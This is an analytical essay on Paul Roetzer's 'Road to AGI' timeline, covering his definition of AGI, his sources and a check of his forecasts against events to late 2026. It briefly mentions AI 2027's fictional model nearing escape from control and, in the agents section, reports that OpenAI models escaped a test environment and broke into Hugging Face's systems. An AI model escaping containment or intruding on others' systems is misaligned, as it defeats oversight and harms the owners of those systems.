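# Paul Roetzer's AGI timelines and the "Road to AGI"

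## Where the timeline came from and what Roetzer means by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people can. The word "general" distinguishes it from older, narrow systems that each did one thing, such as playing chess or generating images. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, and their leaders often guess publicly when it will arrive. Paul Roetzer, an American entrepreneur who teaches business audiences about AI, has turned those guesses into a timeline of stages, each with a range of years, that ends in AGI around the turn of the decade. He first gave the timeline on a podcast in March 2024, presented it at a conference that September as "The Road to AGI", and revised it in March 2025.

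### From a marketing agency to a timeline

Roetzer is not an AI researcher and does not claim to be one. He studied journalism at Ohio University and in 2005 founded a marketing agency in Cleveland, PR 20/20 (later Ready North), which became the first partner agency of the software company HubSpot. He became interested in AI in 2011, when IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In Lay of the Land's *Paul Roetzer (SmarterX & Marketing AI Institute)* (2025), an interview about his career, he recalls working out that Watson was a prediction machine and wondering whether such a machine could plan a client's marketing better than he could. He wrote about the idea in a 2014 book, founded Marketing AI Institute in 2016 to explain AI to marketers, and sold the agency in 2021 to work on AI alone. He made that decision because of *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of the researchers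 behind modern AI. He now heads the institute and a second company, SmarterX, and hosts *The Artificial Intelligence Show* with Mike Kaput, the institute's chief content officer.

The institute nearly failed. Roetzer told Lay of the Land that it lost about $400,000 in 2019 and about $700,000 in 2022, and had about four months of cash left when ChatGPT appeared and the phone started ringing. It sells events and education to people who feel they must catch up with AI, so he has a commercial interest in urgency, though he gives a lot of the teaching away. He also admits that he had expected all software to include AI by 2020, which was right about the direction but too early. He told the same interviewer that his predictions about the future of work could be off by five years either way.

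Roetzer's timeline grew out of a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In October 2023 Adam Brotman, a former chief digital officer of Starbucks, and Andy Sack, a former adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, interviewed Altman for a book then titled *Our AI Journey*. Altman told them that AGI would mean AI able to "achieve novel scientific breakthroughs on its own". When they asked how that would affect consumer marketing, he said that 95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists and creative professionals for would "easily, nearly instantly and at almost no cost be handled by the AI". He put the timing at "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer", which points to late 2028 or after, and added that nobody knew exactly.

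Few people noticed the exchange until Roetzer and Kaput read it out on episode 86 of their podcast, in early March 2024, and Marketing AI Institute wrote it up in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Handle “95%” of Marketing Work*. The quotation then spread quickly among marketers. Altman's 95% figure describes what would happen to marketing work if AGI existed, and it is not based on any study or calculation. His five years are a separate guess about when AI will make scientific discoveries unaided. Many listeners combined the two, and Roetzer ended up answering people who feared that AGI was a few years off and would take everyone's job.

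Roetzer answered the following Monday from a hotel room in Miami, working from an outline he had made during four hours in the airport and on the plane. In Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 87*, he says that even "first draft" may be too generous a name for it. He had followed the field for 13 years and had listened to at least six interviews with AI leaders since the previous show. Although the outline ran to 2030, he told his audience that he could see 12 to 18 months ahead with reasonable confidence and had nothing to offer beyond that.

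Six months later the outline had become a keynote, which Roetzer delivered on 11 September 2024 at MAICON, Marketing AI Institute's annual conference in Cleveland. Brotman and Sack also joined him for a session at the conference. The institute's *MAICON 2024 Bundle* lists the keynote as "The Road to AGI", with a subtitle that describes the timeline as "potential". On 10 March 2025, Roetzer announced a separate podcast series, "Road to AGI (and Beyond)", in an episode that the institute published with a link to the keynote. He opened the series on 27 March with episode 141, in which he presented "AI timeline v2" and moved the earliest date for AGI from 2028 to 2027.

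He meant that episode to be the only solo one, with expert interviews to follow every other week or so on subjects from energy and cybersecurity to education and law. There is no clear sign that they did. The episodes that SmarterX lists for September 2025 are weekly news and "AI Answers", a series that takes audience questions. Its October 2026 list has the same mix, including an "AI Answers" on AGI recorded live at MAICON 2026. In any case, the 2025 timeline came before any such interview. Roetzer built it as an outsider synthesizing what insiders say, using his own conversations with companies and AI labs and what he calls an AGI journal, a running file of articles, podcasts, research reports and posts.

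### What would count as AGI

A predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines AGI, and the field has never agreed on a definition. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it as a graduate student in 1997. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years after Gubrud, and Legg's coinage caught on. Roetzer, like many people, credits Legg with the term.

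In the March 2025 episode from Marketing AI Institute, Roetzer defines AGI as an AI system "generally capable of outperforming the average human at most cognitive tasks", though he warns that he may change this definition. "Generally capable" means that one system must handle many kinds of work, as a person who can play chess can also learn checkers. "Average human" specifies how well the system must perform, which he thinks AI leaders too often leave out.

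Other definitions of AGI differ from Roetzer's in how capable the system must be and how wide a range of tasks it must handle. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a much harder standard to meet than Roetzer's "most". In the interview with Brotman and Sack, Altman's test was scientific discovery, but his company, OpenAI, has used other definitions. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Kahn relates a report that its 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, defines AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human". Most researchers would call that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially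 every cognitive task.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people), generality (how many tasks it does that well) and autonomy. OpenAI drew up its own five-level scale for internal use, which Bloomberg made public in July 2024. The table gives both scales as Roetzer sets them out.

| Level | Google DeepMind: how well the system performs | OpenAI: what the system can do |
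|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No such level |
| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Chatbots: hold a conversation |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners: solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents: take actions |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators: aid in invention |
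| 5 | Superhuman: better than every human | Organizations: do the work of a whole organization |

The two scales use the same numbers for different things. A system at OpenAI's third level can take actions, though perhaps badly, whereas one at Google DeepMind's third level does the work better than nine in ten skilled adults but may need a person to assign every task. Roetzer thinks OpenAI's first level arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022 and its second with o1, the company's first reasoning model, in September 2024. He expects Hassabis would recognize AGI at OpenAI's fourth level, and he guesses that the fifth falls between AGI and superintelligence.

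A single model that did a company's marketing, accounting, legal drafting, customer service and other office work at exactly the 50th percentile of skilled adults in each field would be AGI by Roetzer's definition and "competent" AGI on the Google DeepMind scale. It would fall far short of Musk's definition, which requires AI to surpass the smartest people, because many people in every field would still outperform it. Under the definition Altman gave Brotman and Sack, the answer would depend on whether the model had discovered anything, and for Hassabis it would depend on what the model still could not do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reaches Roetzer's standard in 2027 and its successors overtake the best human in every field in 2032. Roetzer would then date AGI to 2027 and Musk to 2032, even if they agreed on all the facts.

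In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman offered that as the meaning of AGI, and Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." Later in the same conversation, Kahn notes, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

### Why Roetzer sets the bar low, and what that leaves open

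His reason, he argues in the Marketing AI Institute episode, is that most businesses run on average work by average people, and few can fill every post from the top 1% or even the top 10%. He suggests that managers sort their staff into A, B and C players and then ask when a model will match a B player. In March 2025, he thought this had already happened on many individual tasks. He expects the disruption to come when a single model is at least average in marketing, sales, finance, human resources and legal work. Seer Interactive's *Marketing Leaders on the Future of AI*, an attendee's account of the 2024 keynote, reports him saying that what matters is whether AI is "better than the human who would otherwise do the job".

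This is surely the right comparison for an employer, who wouldn't weigh the software against Einstein when deciding whether to fill a vacancy. But "the average human" is different from "the human who would otherwise do the job". The average human cannot prepare company accounts, so a model could beat that person and still be useless to a finance department. On the Google DeepMind scale, it might be no more than "emerging". Roetzer switches between these two standards. When he applies his definition to that scale, he takes it to mean the average *skilled* adult, at the 50th percentile. That reading is also better for anyone planning by his timeline, because the looser one brings the date forward without changing anything a business would notice.

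The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is also open to interpretation. In March 2026 Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed a stricter test, which Kahn describes. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition, and suggest that AGI must at least match the median adult in all ten. They worry that AI's abilities are uneven, far above most people's in mathematics, for example, and far below them in learning from experience. A 2025 framework from a team that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also used ten domains, measured against a well-educated adult, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its score is little guide to the systems of late 2026. Even so, a model can be better than average at most things and still fail at the one faculty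 a particular job depends on.

Roetzer's definition also does not mention autonomy, which OpenAI's charter puts first and Google DeepMind rates separately. A model could outperform the average employee on every task it is given and still need someone to choose the tasks, supply the context and check the results. Such a model would change how a department works but might not replace all of its staff.

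The most awkward mismatch is between Roetzer's definition of AGI and his timeline. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, he begins his description of the AGI stage by saying that new science becomes possible. He means discoveries that were not already implicit in the training data, or "Einstein level stuff", as he put it in Marketing AI Institute's episode 87. Average humans don't make such discoveries, and this test, which is Altman's, is far harder to meet than the B-player standard. So the years he gives for AGI, 2027 to 2030 in the current version, might refer to when a model can do ordinary office work about as well as the ordinary office worker, or to when it can do original research. The first could come well before the second, or after it, and a business would prepare quite differently for each.

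## Turning lab leaders' statements into dates

Roetzer bases the years in his timeline on what he reads and hears, not on a formula, as he explains in Marketing AI Institute's March 2025 podcast episode. Each week he collects about 40 items for the podcast and adds anything relevant to AGI to a journal. To revise the timeline, he rereads the journal, looks for claims that recur across labs, and chooses a range of years that seems to fit them. For the 2025 timeline, he reread twelve months of entries. He recorded the episode the afternoon before its release, and near the end he said he had "just showed up and started talking" and had not yet absorbed much of it himself.

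Roetzer admits he can see only 12 to 18 months ahead, and in the 2025 episode he gave the labs little more credit. He said they have a fair idea of what they can do in the next 12 months, but most of them don't know what will happen with their own models 18 to 24 months out. At the time, 2027, the first year of his AGI range, was still 21 months away. The first year of his 2024 range had been nearly four years away when he gave it. By his own reckoning, then, the dates lie beyond what he or his sources can foresee. His journal is more useful as a record of what insiders expected, and of when they changed their minds, than as a forecast.

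### From "a decade or more" to two or three years

Roetzer dates the top labs' change of mind to early 2023. He recalled in 2025 that they had previously talked about AGI as possible in "a decade or more", but then began to convey growing confidence in a clear path to it within three to five years, which would mean 2026 to 2028.

Roetzer was vaguer on air in 2023. He and Kaput discussed AGI that February in Marketing AI Institute's *The Marketing AI Show Episode 36*, because OpenAI had just published a blog post about planning for it. A month later, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's new model, GPT-4. On that week's episode, Kaput said he had thought they had a couple of decades before they would need to discuss AGI seriously. "At least a couple more years," Roetzer replied. By 13 November, in *The Marketing AI Show Episode 72*, he saw no reason why AGI "isn't a viable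 thing by the end of this decade", a looser forecast than 2026 to 2028. His memory of what the labs were conveying may still be right. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reported Hassabis saying in May that human-level AI might be just a few years away. But Roetzer gave the three-to-five-year window in 2025, and he may have sharpened it in hindsight.

Shane Legg, one of Roetzer's most important sources, had not changed his forecast. He gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) traces that estimate back more than twenty years, to his reading of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When he stood by it in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the date, once decades away, was five years away. Some of what sounded like new urgency at the labs may have reflected old forecasts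 nearing their dates.

Episode 72 also leaves out some of the uncertainty in Legg's estimate by presenting it as an expectation that AGI will arrive "as soon as 2028". Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. Four months afterwards, in Marketing AI Institute's episode 87, Roetzer gave 2028 to 2030 as the period in which Hassabis, Legg and Altman generally expected AGI. Altman's October 2023 guess of five years or slightly longer fits that range well, but Legg's estimate does not, because he put half of his probability before the end of 2028 and left much of the rest for any time after 2030.

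By March 2025 the journal contained much earlier dates. The table lists statements that Roetzer and Kaput discussed that month in the episode that introduced the 2025 timeline and in Marketing AI Institute's episode of 10 March.

| Who, and when | Date given | What the date is for |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher, June 2024 | 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | AGI |
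| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Possibly "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, November 2024 | 2026 or 2027, if progress continues at the same rate | AI above the highest professional level |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | None | OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | AGI-like systems |
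| OpenAI, March 2025 | "Within a few years" | The start of AGI's transformative impact |
| Insiders who spoke to Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, March 2025 | Two to three years, where they had once expected five to 15 | AI that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better |
| Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, March 2025 | Probably 2026 or 2027 | A company claims to have built AGI |

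Roetzer used material of this kind to move the start of his range from 2028 to 2027, leaving the end at 2030. He mentioned AI leaders' growing confidence since the previous summer and the arrival of models that give better answers when they use more computing power on a question. The change is modest, and he did not adopt Amodei's date of 2026. But no rule connects the right-hand columns of the table to "2027 to 2030", and someone else with the same journal could have chosen 2026 to 2029 or 2027 to 2035. He also did not attach a probability to the range. In the same episode he called the chance of AGI strong, said it might take five or seven years or never come, and said that even a 20 to 30% chance by the end of the decade would justify planning.

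Hedges can also disappear when a statement is repeated. Klein's guest was Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Asked about systems that can do almost any cognitive task, Buchanan doubted that "we will quite see that in the next four years", though he did expect something like it. Roetzer read those words aloud on 10 March, but the episode's written summary describes both men as agreeing that AGI is likely within a few years. When Roetzer presented the new timeline two weeks later, he quoted only Klein.

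### AI 2027 and the dates since

A week after the 2025 timeline came out, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a far more dramatic forecast. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In its story about a fictional company, AI agents begin to act like junior employees in mid-2025 and replace entry-level programmers by late 2026. In 2027 the company's models take over its research, until one of them, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of breakthroughs every week and is close to escaping control, while the United States and China race each other. Kokotajlo said he expected AI to be better than people at everything by about the end of 2027, the earliest year Roetzer gives for AI that beats the average person.

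Roetzer read the first 15 or 20 pages of *AI 2027* and skimmed the rest. In an April 2025 Marketing AI Institute episode, he said it came from people with strong credentials and an extreme position, who seemed to find it hard to imagine slower progress or a world that carried on much as before. He found nothing in the scenario impossible, but "it just doesn't mean it's probable", as Marketing AI Institute's *A New Forecast Predicts AGI Could Arrive by 2027* quotes him. He advised most listeners to read Roose's article about the project instead. He thought a chief executive still learning to use ChatGPT would only pull back from AI if given *AI 2027*. That is a reasonable worry for a teacher, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

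By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date back to around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty, and Lifland said that 2027 remained possible but that the group's median had moved back by roughly three years. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who had rejected the 2027 date from the start, complained that the United States had built national policy on it. Roetzer responded in Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why* that nobody really knows: "It may be 2030, it may be sooner, it may be later." The article gives his range as 2026 to 2030, which starts a year earlier than the March timeline, even though the best-known forecasters were moving their dates later. He may only have been speaking loosely, but it is hard to tell because he gave no reason for the change.

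He also argued that the delay should make no difference to a business. Even if the labs shut down tomorrow and left only the current models, he said, "everything changes anyway", and a company that treated 2030 as a reason to wait would fall behind its competitors. That may be true, but it is an argument for adopting existing AI, and it would apply equally if AGI were fifty years away.

That December, Legg and Hassabis both appeared on Google DeepMind's podcast, and Roetzer and Kaput discussed the interviews in SmarterX's last episode of the year. Legg repeated his 50% chance by 2028, specifying that he meant "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. He thought full AGI might follow within a decade of that. He also proposed a test in which a team gets a month or two with the system, can look inside it, and tries to find a cognitive task that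 people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team fails, the system is AGI. Legg's forecast is the most useful of those Roetzer collects for checking his own, because Legg uses a similar threshold for AGI, states a probability, and has kept to the same year for well over a decade.

Hassabis gave no date in what the hosts reported. He predicted a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, but he spent much of the interview on what was still missing. He said models could answer one question at PhD level and make mistakes below high-school level on another. They did not keep learning after release, and they needed a better grasp of physical cause and effect. He said DeepMind was putting half its resources into new ideas and half into making models bigger. Kaput introduced Legg's and Hassabis's remarks as "AGI predictions from two of the biggest and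 best in ai", and Roetzer thought they were speaking up "because they know it's, it's near". Legg's even odds and Hassabis's list of gaps are both more cautious than that.

In 2026 the forecasts shortened again. A World Economic Forum presenter introduced a conversation between Hassabis and Amodei at Davos by saying that AGI "could now be just a few years away". In June, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis told an audience there that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", the point at which AI starts to transform the world faster than people can follow. By September OpenAI was speaking of an "AGI era". In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier again. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its forecasters expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive probably in 2027, unless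 companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In about twenty months, the same forecasters had moved from 2027 to roughly 2030 and most of the way back.

### What the agreement is worth

Roetzer's main argument for taking these dates seriously is that so many people give similar ones. He says researchers "bounce around between these labs", go to the same parties in San Francisco, and all see the same things. In his view, either they are all wrong or AGI is coming very fast.

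The parties weaken Roetzer's case, because agreement is strong evidence when people reached their views separately, and these people share employers, friends and gossip. They can all be wrong for the same reason, such as extending the same upward curve. If the errors in *n* estimates have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as good as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With ten lab leaders and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or fewer than two independent forecasters. Journalists add less evidence than they seem to, since Klein was passing on what people in labs and government had told him. A single conversation in San Francisco could reach the AGI journal through both a lab leader's podcast and a newspaper column, and be mistaken for two independent pieces of evidence.

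The speakers are also predicting different things, as the last column of the table shows. Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 is for AI that is better than the best professionals. If he is right, AI should pass Roetzer's benchmark of the average person even earlier, so Amodei's date can't simply be counted with Legg's as a second prediction for the late 2020s.

Lab leaders also have a financial reason to give early dates, because investors would be unlikely to put large sums into something due in 2060. Days after Roetzer presented the 2025 timeline, OpenAI closed a $40 billion funding round, which it announced as "New funding to build towards AGI". It expected to burn nearly $7 billion in cash that year and about $20 billion in 2027. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had just raised $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion while planning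 no product until it had built superintelligence. Roetzer allows for exaggeration in one case, warning that Musk has been promising self-driving cars since about 2016. He is much gentler with Hassabis and Legg, who he feels are in it "for the right reasons". They may well be, but sincere people can still forecast badly. Money also can't explain every short date, since Kokotajlo gave up a job at OpenAI and Buchanan was not raising funds.

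Roetzer's method looks for recurring statements, so it tends to miss dissenting views. In 2024 the dissenter was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun held that AI must learn like a toddler, who understands a good deal about the physical world before learning to speak. Roetzer included this idea in his account of how models would develop in 2025 and 2026, when he thought video and simulated data might supply that kind of learning, but his date range did not reflect LeCun's doubts about timing. When he presented the new timeline a year later, he did not return to LeCun's objection. He described dissenters as "complete pessimists" who see no chance of AGI, and said they had no argument. That is a fair answer to anyone certain that AGI won't happen, but it doesn't address people who think that AGI is possible and that 2030 is too early.

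He was more generous a week later, when he discussed *AI 2027*. He pointed out that the rival camps in AI have often worked in the same labs, on the same projects, with the same information, yet some of them foresee catastrophe while LeCun finds the question ludicrous. This is true but awkward for him, because if people who have seen the same models come to opposite conclusions about where they lead, seeing the models does not settle the matter. In the same episode Kaput quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks human-level AI "extremely unlikely in the next 20 years". Her claim is easy to accept, but twenty years from 2025 runs to 2045, so someone could agree with her and still think Roetzer's range much too early.

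Still, Roetzer can fairly reply that insiders work with models the public has not seen, and that listening to them has helped before. Altman wrote in March 2021 that machines able to think and understand were on the way. Roetzer and Kaput's book, published in 2022 before ChatGPT, had a section on what happens when machines can write like humans. Most business leaders ignored such signs and were then taken by surprise. This precedent is weaker evidence about AGI, because in 2021 the labs already had models that could write, and the open question was when the public would notice. But it shows that an outsider who follows the labs closely can be a year or more ahead of everyone else.

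Roetzer's case for preparing holds even if his dates are wrong. A 20 to 30% chance of AGI by 2030 is enough to justify preparing, since companies insure their warehouses against fires that are far less likely. Shared gossip and financial motives are good reasons to discount the insiders' confidence, but a sensible board could ignore the possibility of AGI only if that discount brought the chance down to a few percent. The argument applies equally to 2027 and 2032, so it can't be used to choose which year to plan for.

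## Checking the five stages against events

Roetzer's five stages are better language models (the systems behind chatbots), multimodal models (which handle images, audio and video as well as text), AI agents that take actions, humanoid robots, and AGI. The table compares the dates given for them in Marketing AI Institute's *Reactions to Sam Altman's Bombshell AI Quote* (March 2024), Seer Interactive's account of the September 2024 keynote, and Marketing AI Institute's March 2025 episode.

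| Stage | March 2024 | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model advances | 2024, continuing | 2024–2025 | 2025 |
| Multimodal AI "explosion" | 2025–2026 | 2025–2026 | 2025–2026 |
| AI agents "explosion" | 2025–2027 | 2025–2027 | 2025–2027 |
| Robotics "explosion" | 2026–2030 | Not in the account | 2026–2030 |
| Emergence of AGI | 2028–2030 | 2028–2030 | 2027–2030 |

The 2025 episode was titled "The AI Timeline is Accelerating", but the only date that moved earlier was the start of the AGI window, by one year. The windows for multimodal AI, agents and robots stayed the same as in 2024. That is odd, because Roetzer treats agents as a step toward AGI, and faster progress should have moved the agent window earlier too.

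He changed the content of the first stage more than its dates. Labs had long relied on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. By March 2025 he thought these still worked but had been giving smaller returns since the previous fall. The labs had also found a second way to improve models through test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. A model gets more answers right when it works through hard problems step by step before replying. He also thought the leading models were becoming interchangeable. GPT-4 had kept OpenAI ahead for about two years, but a new model now led for three months, or six at most. He expected the labs to compete on private data, finished products and access to customers instead.

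The older scaling laws still held. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But test-time compute may have been oversold. One of the main pieces of evidence in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* is that this kind of scaling "wasn't as big as believed".

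### Language models and multimodal AI

Roetzer's clearest miss is GPT-5. In March 2024 he repeated a podcast's report that OpenAI had finished training it and would release it between May and July, and added that he expected it sooner. It came out in August 2025, more than a year late. The forecast looked only a few months ahead, well within the 12 to 18 months for which he claims reasonable confidence. When he reviewed the first timeline in March 2025, GPT-5 had still not been released, but he said there was nothing in the timeline that he "just got completely wrong".

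He predicted more accurately how people would test models. In 2025 he expected evaluations to move away from "pure IQ tests" in subjects such as math and biology and toward tests of the work a lawyer or marketer does. By September 2026 the software companies Zapier and Box were testing Astra on tasks modeled on their customers' work, and researchers had built similar tests from freelance projects.

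For the multimodal stage, Roetzer predicted that AI-generated images, voices and video would become indistinguishable from reality. When he revised the timeline, video generators could keep a person's appearance consistent for about seven to ten seconds. Two months later Google released Veo 3, which produced short videos with matching speech and sound. Roetzer was right about the direction, but he also expected the leading models to take in and produce every kind of material, and one lab built a leading model that doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model when it appeared that April, notes that it "outputs text only".

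### Agents and robots

In 2024 Roetzer compared AI agents to GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models that were interesting but not very useful. He expected agents to start taking actions reliably between 2025 and 2027, with little or no human oversight. In 2025 he complained that technology companies called everything an agent. He compared real agents to a Tesla with "full self-driving", which still needs a person ready to take the wheel. He thought they would begin with narrow jobs such as research and become more general later.

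Agents have improved quickly since then. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested how often evaluators judged agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

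Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a harder test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but in research the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

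Roetzer's window for the growth of agents looks right, and it has a year left. But agents are still unreliable. A manager who gets professional-quality work four times in ten has to check all ten pieces. The two tests are also evidence against his idea that models have become interchangeable. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, yet Fable was clearly better at Epoch AI's own tasks.

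His best forecast about agents is older than the timeline. In episode 237 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, recorded on 4 September 2026, he recalled predicting in a February 2023 blog post that AI would learn to use a keyboard and mouse. At the time, sending one marketing email through HubSpot took at least 21 clicks, and he thought a spoken or typed request would replace them. Astra now scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such workflows across several applications. He gave no date, but his method was sounder than collecting lab leaders' guesses about AGI, because he named a specific ability and based the prediction on published research, including a project called World of Bits that began in 2016.

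He also expected privacy and security worries to slow companies' adoption of agents, especially those that can see everything on an employee's screen. The worry was reasonable, given that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Roetzer still believed that traditional companies were absorbing the AI assistants of 2024, though this was only his impression from working with them.

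The robotics stage is mostly still to come. Roetzer expected a few narrow commercial uses first, widespread ones from perhaps 2028 to 2030, and household robots in the decade after. In his 2025 episode, he also quoted Elon Musk's more precise targets of 5,000 Tesla Optimus robots that year and 500,000 a year within three years. It would be unfair to hold Roetzer to those targets, because he warned that people were exaggerating how soon robots would affect daily life. His own forecast was more cautious, but no events in 2026 could have disproved it.

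Several other forecasts have the same weakness. He predicted models "10 to 100 times more powerful" in 2025 and 2026, and models 1,000 to 1 million times more capable by 2029 or 2030. Nobody can check these figures because he never said what he was multiplying, and capability, unlike training compute, has no unit. "Rapid expansion of valuable use cases" and disruption that becomes "more tangible" would fit almost any year since 2023. An "explosion" that lasts two to five years could start slowly and then speed up, or the reverse. He was more precise in March 2025, when he guessed that the first billion-dollar company with one to ten people would appear within a couple of years. That forecast will clearly have succeeded or failed by about March 2027.

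### New science as the sign of AGI

In 2024 Roetzer said AI could already search through more data than people could handle in many lifetimes, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did when it predicted the shapes of proteins. He expected this to produce medical breakthroughs within a year or two, but he did not count them as new science, which had to go beyond the training data. His examples of new science were nuclear fusion, interplanetary travel and "new mathematical formulas", and he thought such work was "probably not possible until we get to AGI". In 2025 he added new drugs and "solutions to math problems" to these examples.

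If new science is the marker, AGI arrived in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). By early December, AI had helped mathematics as a whole move much faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

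The mix of results is evidence against one defence of the marker, that this is only brute-force search, as with AlphaFold. Brute-force search should be best at finding counterexamples, since a single case can disprove a conjecture. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A better objection applies to the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, that discovery was less independent, but his claim doesn't explain the other results.

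Yet the same year's AI does not clearly meet Roetzer's definition of AGI, which is about ordinary cognitive work. If a model matched the professionals in the freelance test, evaluators should judge its work at least as good as theirs about half the time or more. The best score, 41.3%, is close but short, and the projects cover only some of the work people do. Today's models would pass on the looser reading of "the average human", since most people could not do the freelance projects either.

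Original discovery was a poor marker for AGI. Roetzer assumed it would need a system already good at most other things, but AI solved famous problems in mathematics before it could reliably produce a good research report. One likely reason is that a computer can check many proofs, so a model can keep trying until one works, whereas nobody can check a marketing plan that way. If he kept the marker and dropped the definition, AGI would have arrived a year before his window opened, with no noticeable effect on most offices.

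### A claim of AGI and a model too dangerous to release

Two of the March 2025 forecasts have clear enough deadlines to be scored. Roetzer thought it more than 50% likely that, within one to two years, an AI lab would claim to have achieved AGI, though he didn't know whether the claim would be true.

It took about 17 months. When OpenAI introduced Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a more direct statement from an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Brockman avoided a formal declaration. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he said the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept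 or spiritual concept". Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

The president of a leading lab said at a product launch that AGI was probably here. That seems close enough to count the forecast as correct, though a strict judge might wait for an official statement. Roetzer deserves credit, but one correct forecast can't show whether the right probability was 55% or 95%.

Whether AGI has arrived is a separate question. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal, points out that Brockman gave no definition or test, and it gathered the evidence on Astra instead. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but the test's makers warn that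 a perfect score would not prove AGI. The AGI Society also notes that the Navier–Stokes solution came from a stronger internal model and that Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. This matters because Roetzer's definition requires a single system.

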